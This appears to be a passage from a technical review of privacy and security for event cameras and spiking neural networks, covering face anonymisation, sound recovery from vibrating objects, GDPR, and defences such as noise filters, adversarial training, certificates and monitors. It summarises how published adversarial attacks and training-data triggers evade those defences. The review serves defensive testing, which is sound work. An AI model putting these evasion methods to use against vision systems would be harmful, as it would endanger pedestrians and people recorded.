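**Synthetic faces.** Müller and colleagues reconstruct greyscale images from the events, find the face and replace it with one made by an image generator. They then use the v2e simulator to convert the new face into events, which replace the original ones. Face detection worked as often as before, and the head's direction differed from the original by 3.3 degrees on average, close to the 2.6 degrees between two recordings of the same person.

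The low similarity score shows that the new face looks different to a recognition network that works on pictures. It does not show that the recording is anonymous. The researchers tested neither a network such as EventFace, which reads events directly, nor an attacker who knows how the replacement works. Clothing and body shape remain, and so does the general pattern of facial movement. To hide the seam, the method also keeps some original events just inside the edge of the face, with probability

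P = exp(−d² / 2s²)

where d is the distance from the edge and s sets the width of the blend. At d = s, 61 percent of the original events survive. The inserted events also fall at regular time steps, which would show an attacker which part of the recording is artificial.

Tamgaç tested random changes that need no training. When the polarity of 10 percent of events was flipped, software still identified the person in 87.8 percent of clips, down from 92.5 percent. Flipping 30 percent lowered this to 53.8 percent, mostly because the software no longer found a face in a third of the clips. When it did find one, it still identified the person correctly 80.9 percent of the time. The reconstruction network had not been retrained on altered events, so these figures probably overstate the protection.

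Tools designed for photographs may not help either. *Privacy Preservation in Event-Based Vision* (Oprescu, 2026), also from Delft, tested software that adds digital make-up to faces so that face recognition mistakes one person for another. The software was 56 percent less effective on reconstructed faces than on the original video frames. But even on the original frames it succeeded only 12.9 percent of the time, perhaps because it had learned to imitate one person and the test measured resemblance to another. Oprescu also added the make-up after reconstruction, which an attacker would have no reason to do. A more realistic test would put real make-up on a face before recording it.

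### Sound from vibrating objects

The fine timing of events can reveal sound that ordinary video usually misses. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate, often by much less than a pixel and more than 1,000 times a second. Comparing whole frames of a 30-frame-per-second video can track vibrations only up to 15 cycles a second. In *EvMic*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2025) used an event camera to recover speech and music from such vibrations.

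They relate the events to the sound by

p · C ≈ −L′ · α · Δq

Here p and C are as before, L′ is the brightness gradient on the object, Δq is the change in sound pressure, and α measures how much the material moves in response. The movement is tiny, so only a steep brightness gradient produces enough events. The researchers therefore projected a pattern of laser dots onto the object. A network trained on simulated vibrations then combined the events around the dots into a sound signal with up to 8,000 samples a second.

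The real recordings were of a crisp packet, loudspeakers and pieces of glitter paper. The recovered music followed the main notes closely, and the system could separate the left and right channels of a stereo recording by filming two loudspeakers. Speech was much harder to recover, scoring 0.38 from the crisp packet and 0.51 from a loudspeaker on a standard intelligibility measure that approaches 1 for perfect speech. In both cases the error was stronger than the speech signal. The scores may be somewhat too low, because the microphone recordings used for comparison contained echoes and did not line up exactly with the recovered sound.

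The tests are evidence that an event camera can act as a weak microphone under favourable conditions. They depended on laser dots, and the researchers note that laser power and lighting affect the result, so they do not show that stored recordings of a street or living room contain conversations. Researchers had already recovered sound with high-speed frame cameras. Where speech is a concern, narrowing the pixel bandwidth should suppress the fastest vibrations, although the same change did not protect against face identification in Ali Ali's simulation.

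### Event recordings under data-protection law

The main European Union law on recordings of people is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition does not depend on the format, so a recording can be personal data even if it contains no images. Under recital 26, a person is identifiable if the operator or someone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used.

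The regulation does not mention event cameras, so applying it to them takes some interpretation. Close-up recordings of faces would probably count as personal data, since freely available software can match them to a person. A recording of a distant figure a few pixels high might not, unless the place and time reveal who it was.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for biometric data processed to identify a specific person. Under Recital 51, photographs do not automatically fall under these rules, and the same reasoning should apply to an event recording of a face. Using a system such as EventFace to identify the person in the recording would bring it under the stricter rules. Müller and colleagues also refer to the EU's AI Act, which applies alongside the GDPR and regulates AI systems, including some uses of biometric identification.

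A protected recording can still fall under data-protection law. An encrypted recording remains personal data for whoever holds the key. An operator would also struggle to call a recording anonymous if a retrained network could still identify 40 percent of the people in it, as in AnonyNoise's gesture test. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the operator to complete a data-protection impact assessment before starting large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area.

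## Choosing defences and checking that they hold

Anonymising a recording does not protect the model that processes it. A developer can protect the model by filtering the events, training the model to tolerate altered events, monitoring the stream for anomalies, or checking the result against another sensor. Noise filters are a natural first choice because most event cameras need one anyway.

### Noise filters as a defence

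A moving edge sets off neighbouring pixels at almost the same time, while noise events are mostly isolated. A background-activity filter uses this difference. For each pixel, it stores the time of the latest event at any neighbouring pixel. When the pixel itself produces an event at time t, the filter keeps it only if

t − t_neighbour ≤ T

where T is the longest gap allowed. A second setting determines how many pixels away a neighbour may be. In the earlier example of six events in a row of four pixels, a filter with T = 5 milliseconds and a reach of one pixel would remove the first two events if the row had been quiet before, and keep the other four. In a full image, activity in the rows above and below would usually preserve the first two as well. A distant pedestrian a few pixels high has fewer active neighbours and can lose more.

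A mask filter removes all events from any pixel whose event count exceeds a limit. The published version counts events over the whole recording before filtering, so a live system would have to count over the last few seconds instead.

*DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) tested both filters against deliberate attacks. The paper's text reverses the background filter's rule, but its algorithm matches the rule above. The two small spiking networks used in the tests correctly classified 92.04 percent of unaltered gestures and 95 percent of unaltered N-MNIST digits. Each attack changed the frames of events before filtering. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack.

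| Attack | Gestures, no filter | N-MNIST, no filter | Gestures, best background filter | Gestures, mask filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: calculated changes in some frames | 15.15% | 4% | Over 90% | High |
| Frame: events all round the border | 9.85% | 8% | Little improvement | High |
| Corner: a growing group of events in a corner | 0% | 0% | 15.15% | High |
| Dash: two neighbouring pixels at a time | 0% | 0% | 28.41% | High |
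| Dash designed to pass the mask filter | 7.95% | – | 59.09% | 71.21% |

The background filter stopped only the sparse attack. In the frame, corner and dash attacks, the added events are adjacent and continue throughout the recording, so each one has a recent neighbour and passes the filter. The mask filter stopped all four ordinary attacks if its limit was high enough to spare the gesture. It could identify the attacked pixels because they were far more active than the rest. Masking them removed little of interest from these recordings because they lay at the edge of the image, but on a road it could hide a pedestrian who first appears there.

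The fifth attack switches to new pixels before any one pixel becomes conspicuous. When the filter's limit was higher than the one the attack was designed for, accuracy fell below 23.5 percent on gestures and below 2 percent on N-MNIST. A much stricter limit of 25 events raised accuracy on gestures to 71.21 percent. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of about 21 points to the attack, but in their preliminary test the same strict filter lowered accuracy by more than 20 points with no attack. Nearly all the loss therefore seems to come from the filter. On N-MNIST, the best version of the attack lowered accuracy by at least 65 points.

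These attacks are crude by current standards, and later ones look more like the data the filters are designed to keep. SpikeFool often adds events in small patches, which should help them pass a background filter. An attack that changes only timestamps leaves every pixel's event count unchanged, so a mask filter based on whole recordings removes the same pixels as it would without the attack. In the more recent tests described above, point-cloud filters weakened the MA-ADV attack considerably, but the refractory filter tested by Yu and colleagues did little to stop their attack. A filter is still useful for removing noise, but a developer who also relies on it for security should test it against these newer attacks.

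### Training a model to tolerate altered input

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 4 to 26 points in the attack studies where it had a useful effect. Researchers have developed several variants for spiking networks. One limits the weights so that no layer can amplify a small change much. Another penalises the network during training if its error depends on many input values at once. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes training that keeps neurons' totals away from the firing threshold. With a threshold of 1, a tiny change in input makes a neuron at 0.99 fire but not one at 0.6.

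Wang and colleagues found that researchers had overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. They attacked networks trained with several of these methods, including some trained on CIFAR10-DVS. The networks' training allowed each input value to change by up to 8/255, a limit borrowed from photographs. In a grid of event counts, one added event changes a cell by 1, about 32 times that limit. A network can therefore pass a test at this limit without being tested on a single added event. Before relying on a model described as robust, a developer should ask for the limit in events and milliseconds.

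Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy much more in detectors. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking detectors on ordinary photographs. After 20 rounds of adversarial training, the mAP of one detector, EMS-YOLO (counting boxes with at least 50 percent overlap), fell from 0.59 to 0.16 on clean images and rose only from 0.05 to 0.08 under attack. The same training made another spiking detector somewhat more robust, with the usual loss of some clean accuracy, so the training method alone does not explain EMS-YOLO's failure.

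Training against natural faults takes less computation. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) address lost events, inexact timestamps and changes of speed in *PAFS* without retraining the main network. They train a small add-on using clean and deliberately damaged recordings. They then look for firing patterns in the network's last layers that accompany the add-on's remaining errors, and train a simple correction based on those patterns. On one dataset, the additions amount to about 0.34 percent of the network's size. Compared with the add-on alone, the correction raised average accuracy on damaged recordings by at most 3.06 points and accuracy under the worst type of damage by at most 3.65 points. The additions may be worthwhile for a camera with an unreliable readout, but random damage is a much easier test than events chosen by an attacker.

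*Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* reports larger gains from a defence designed for neuromorphic hardware. The defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 82.1 to 18.7 percent and of timing changes from 75.8 to 25.1 percent, at about 45 microjoules per result. Anyone considering it would also need to know how much it lowers accuracy on clean data and how it performs against an attack designed to defeat it.

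### Guarantees and what they cover

A test can show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given input.

One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate the lowest and highest total each neuron could reach. Take the leaky neuron from the first section, which keeps 90 percent of its total at each step and has a threshold of 1. Suppose it receives pulses worth 0.3 at steps 1 and 3, and the attacker may add one pulse at step 2. The total at step 3 is 0.543 without the extra pulse and 0.813 with it. Both are below 1, so the neuron certainly stays silent. If the pulses were worth 0.4, the totals would be 0.724 and 1.084, so the calculation could not rule out an output pulse and would have to pass both possibilities on to the next layer. This uncertainty tends to grow from layer to layer, so the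 proof can fail even for a model that no attack could fool.

*Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts this kind of calculation to spiking neurons, for both ordinary numbers and pulses as input, and uses it during training. At best, this training reduced errors under attack by 37.7 percent, with a 3.7 percent loss of the original accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) notes that these bounds cover variants of the MNIST digits. Other guarantees apply to photographs that software first turns into random pulses, which is not how an event camera produces events.

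Formal verification turns the neurons' rules and the permitted changes into a logical or mathematical problem for a solver. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the number of possible states as the main obstacle. If each neuron can be in 10 states, 20 neurons have 10²⁰ possible combinations of states, and useful networks have thousands of neurons.

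An assessor can also check every permitted change if there are few enough. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) does this for a set of timing changes to speech recordings. It records the outcome of every change, whereas earlier methods could stop at the first one that altered the answer. The full record shows whether a few recordings account for most of the failures. An assessor could test a pedestrian detector the same way by shifting whole recordings, or blocks of them, by a few fixed amounts. If events can move individually, checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. When each of 100 events may come one step earlier, stay in place or come one step later, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.

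None of these guarantees covers a detector that processes road scenes. For now, a developer can use certificates for small components but has to test the complete system by attacking it.

### Are spiking networks more robust by nature?

The claim that spiking networks are inherently more robust to attack goes back at least to Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*. On small photographs, their spiking networks kept more accuracy under attack than comparable ordinary networks, especially when the attacker did not know the model. They credited the encoder, which partly hid small changes in brightness by turning each pixel's brightness into random pulses, and the neurons' leak, which also reduced the effect of small changes. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) make a more recent case for the claim in *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms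 Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks*, published in *Nature Communications*.

The first reason does not apply to event cameras, because their events reach the network without a random encoder. The second might, but the measurements behind such claims depend heavily on the attack. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) found that attack success differed greatly between the best and worst of seven surrogate gradients. Which one did worst also varied between experiments, so assessors cannot rely on a single choice. Wang and colleagues add that standard attacks on robust spiking networks were still improving after hundreds of steps.

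A network's architecture also affects its robustness. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that the spiking network SEW-ResNet, with no defence, resisted attacks about as well as several networks with specialised defences, while the closely related Spiking-ResNet did not. In the study of the timing attack Null, SEW-ResNet was also the most resistant of four networks, but an attention network without spikes did better than the other spiking network. Whether a network uses spikes is therefore a poor predictor of its security. A developer might choose a spiking network to save energy, but should test its robustness like that of any other model.

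### Monitoring the stream and the output

A monitor tries to notice that something is wrong, so that the vehicle can slow down or rely on another sensor. Varying the length of its time windows can make some timing attacks harder to hide, as described earlier. De Miranda Neto proposes a check that compares the events with what the vehicle's own motion should produce. A motion sensor supplies the vehicle's movement, software predicts the time surface (the map of how recently each pixel produced an event), and the monitor calculates the Pearson correlation between the predicted and observed surfaces:

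r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the observed and predicted values at pixel i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result is 1 if the two surfaces rise and fall together perfectly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. In the illustration, the alarm sounds when the result is below 0.4.

In the six-event example, the observed surface was 1, 0.45, 0.67 and 0. Without the last event, at pixel 1, the predicted surface would have been 0.20, 0.45, 0.67 and 0, and its correlation with the observed surface would have been 0.42. One unexpected event among four pixels almost triggers the alarm, but one among 300,000 pixels would make no noticeable difference. To detect a small patch of false events, the monitor would have to compare small regions separately.

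De Miranda Neto tested the measure on half a second of simulated events from a disk moving across a textured background. For a tenth of a second, the light dropped by 85 percent, as at the entrance to a tunnel. With the simulated threshold of 0.15, this drop is enough to trigger 12 OFF events at every pixel. The correlation fell from about 0.93 to below 0 and recovered within about 30 milliseconds of the light's return.

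The prediction in this test came from a second simulation of the same scene without the drop in light. A car has no such simulation of the road ahead, so it would have to estimate the distance of every surface, and even then it could not predict a pedestrian stepping off the kerb from its own motion. De Miranda Neto lists an unexpected obstacle as one possible cause of an alarm and suggests that the measure might also reveal injected events, but the test included no real recordings and no deliberate attacker. The time surface also keeps only the time of each pixel's latest event, so changes to polarities or earlier events would not affect the correlation.

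In the same paper, de Miranda Neto suggests skipping the detector while successive windows of events remain similar. This saves computation, but de Miranda Neto acknowledges that it can delay the response to a sudden change in a quiet scene, which makes it risky for a pedestrian detector.

*EventDiffusion* (2026) tests a different measure on real recordings. The researchers took seven short samples from three public datasets and changed the number of events and their polarity, positions and times in controlled ways. The measure compares a recording with its undamaged original, so it can't serve as a live alarm, but it suits laboratory work such as deciding whether an alteration is larger than ordinary variation.

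Counting detections can miss an attack that leaves a detector with many boxes, nearly all of them wrong. The attack made detections disappear in three of the four detectors that Kang and Baek tested, with SpikeYOLO losing 85.6 percent of its boxes. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, lost only 29 percent, but its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042 because nearly all the remaining boxes were wrong. A stronger attack removed 89 percent of EMS-YOLO's boxes, which would have been easier to notice. The wrong boxes tended to be smaller and have lower confidence, which a monitor might use, but the pattern varied too much between images for a fixed limit to work. Kang and Baek saw this failure in only one detector and only on photographs, so it may not occur with events. It is still a reason to check where the boxes are, and to test with weak attacks as well as strong ones.

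### Hazards that arise without a fault

De Miranda Neto designed the correlation measure with ISO 21448 in mind. This standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise in a road vehicle without any malfunction. For example, an event camera that produces no events from a motionless pedestrian is working as designed, but the car may still hit the pedestrian. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Deliberate attacks fall under vehicle cybersecurity.

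The division is less clear in a test programme, because testers can use the same recordings to investigate both SOTIF hazards and attacks. For example, a striped coat that hides someone is a SOTIF hazard if the effect is accidental, but an attack if someone designed the coat to have it.

According to de Miranda Neto, none of the three documents explicitly covers event cameras, and surveys have criticised ISO 21448 for lacking numerical acceptance criteria. A developer therefore has to set and justify limits for the particular vehicle. De Miranda Neto also argues that certification requires a measure of stream quality that does not depend on any detector. Such a measure could be useful evidence, but good stream quality does not show that the model detects pedestrians.

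### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor helps most when the attacker has to deceive it in a different way. Someone who edits the event stream must also gain access to the second sensor's data. A printed pattern that confuses a detector of moving edges should have little effect on radar, which measures reflected radio waves. An ordinary camera may also help, since Lin and colleagues could locate the wearers of their paper suit in greyscale images. However, they did not test the sensors together, and their results may have excluded people whom the image detector missed.

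Attacks that use light are harder to defend against by pairing an event camera with a frame camera, because one pulsed lamp can add events and also darken or stripe the frames. Radar would be a better partner for the event camera against these attacks. Combining sensors also does little against poisoned training data if one network learns from both inputs, since the trigger needs to be in only one of them.

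How the system resolves disagreement between sensors matters as much as the choice of sensor. Suppose the event detector misses a person in the suit 46 percent of the time, as it did outdoors, radar misses the same person 5 percent of the time, and the two fail independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects the person, the system misses them 2.3 percent of the time. If both sensors must agree, it misses them 48.7 percent of the time, which is worse than the event detector alone. However, braking on either signal makes it easier for an attacker to cause a false stop, because they need to deceive only one sensor.

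Evidence from other sensors gives reason for caution about combining sensors as a defence. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 attack studies in their survey proposed this, often without testing whether it would stop the attack. Only six studies included attacks on the step that combines the sensor data. Some published attacks deceive several sensors at once, for example by using objects that interfere with a camera, lidar and radar together. Khan and colleagues also simulated a coordinated attack with an infrared laser and false lidar signals, which produced a convincing false obstacle.

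The driving and robot-arm studies described earlier show that events and frames together work better than either alone in some difficult conditions, but they measured accuracy without an attacker. In a system such as DAGR, false events could in principle cause an error in a detection that would have been correct from the image alone. A developer should test the combined system with each input altered separately, and then with both altered.

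### A checklist for a pedestrian detector

The first step is to turn "safe enough" into a number. Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres a second, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road. It needs about 20 metres to stop. If the detector should find pedestrians at 40 metres, the car has 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to react. Allowing 0.2 seconds for computing and the brakes leaves 1 second. The system therefore fails if it loses a pedestrian within 40 metres for more than 1 second. On a wet road the limit would be shorter.

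In the paper-suit test, three missed sequences in a row would exceed this limit. If misses were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 41 percent indoors and 10 percent outdoors, so the tested detector would fail without a tracker or second sensor.

| Assumed attacker | Test | Measure | Pass condition | Repeat test by an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Night, rain, flicker, tunnels, people standing still | Longest loss of a pedestrian, false braking | No loss over 1 second, false braking within the car's limit | Not applicable |
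| Person in printed clothing | Plain, random and optimised patterns on the same material | As above | As above | Pattern optimised against the detector, tracker and second sensor together |
| Person with a lamp | Steady light, random flashes and chosen pulses, by day and night | As above, plus events lost at the readout | As above, or a warning in time for the car to slow down | Pulses chosen with knowledge of the anti-flicker filter |
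| Someone who can edit the event stream | Added, deleted and moved events at several budgets | As above, for each budget | No loss over 1 second unless an alarm sounds first | Changes calculated with the filter and monitor in place |
| Supplier of training data | Timing checks, plausible triggers, a reference model trained on trusted data | Difference from the reference model in misses and response time | No difference beyond normal variation between training runs | Trigger designed to pass the timing checks |

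The last column needs the most care. A noise filter, like a spiking neuron, has no useful derivative, so a standard attack may fail and make the system look more robust than it is. The assessor can replace the filter with a smooth approximation when calculating the attack, or change events one at a time and measure the effect on the complete system. The final test has to use the real filter. For a spiking network, it should also use several surrogate gradients. The attack should continue until further steps no longer increase the error.

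The number of trials limits what an assessor can conclude from a pass. If the system never fails in 300 independent trials, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below 1 percent. If it never fails in 30 trials, the rate could still be almost 10 percent. Sequences cut from the same minute of a recording are not independent trials, so the assessor needs recordings with different people, places and lighting.

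Each defence should also be tested by itself on the first row, because a filter or a robustly trained model may miss faint pedestrians that an undefended model would have detected. Any later change to the sensor's thresholds, the filter, the model or the chip requires a new round of tests.
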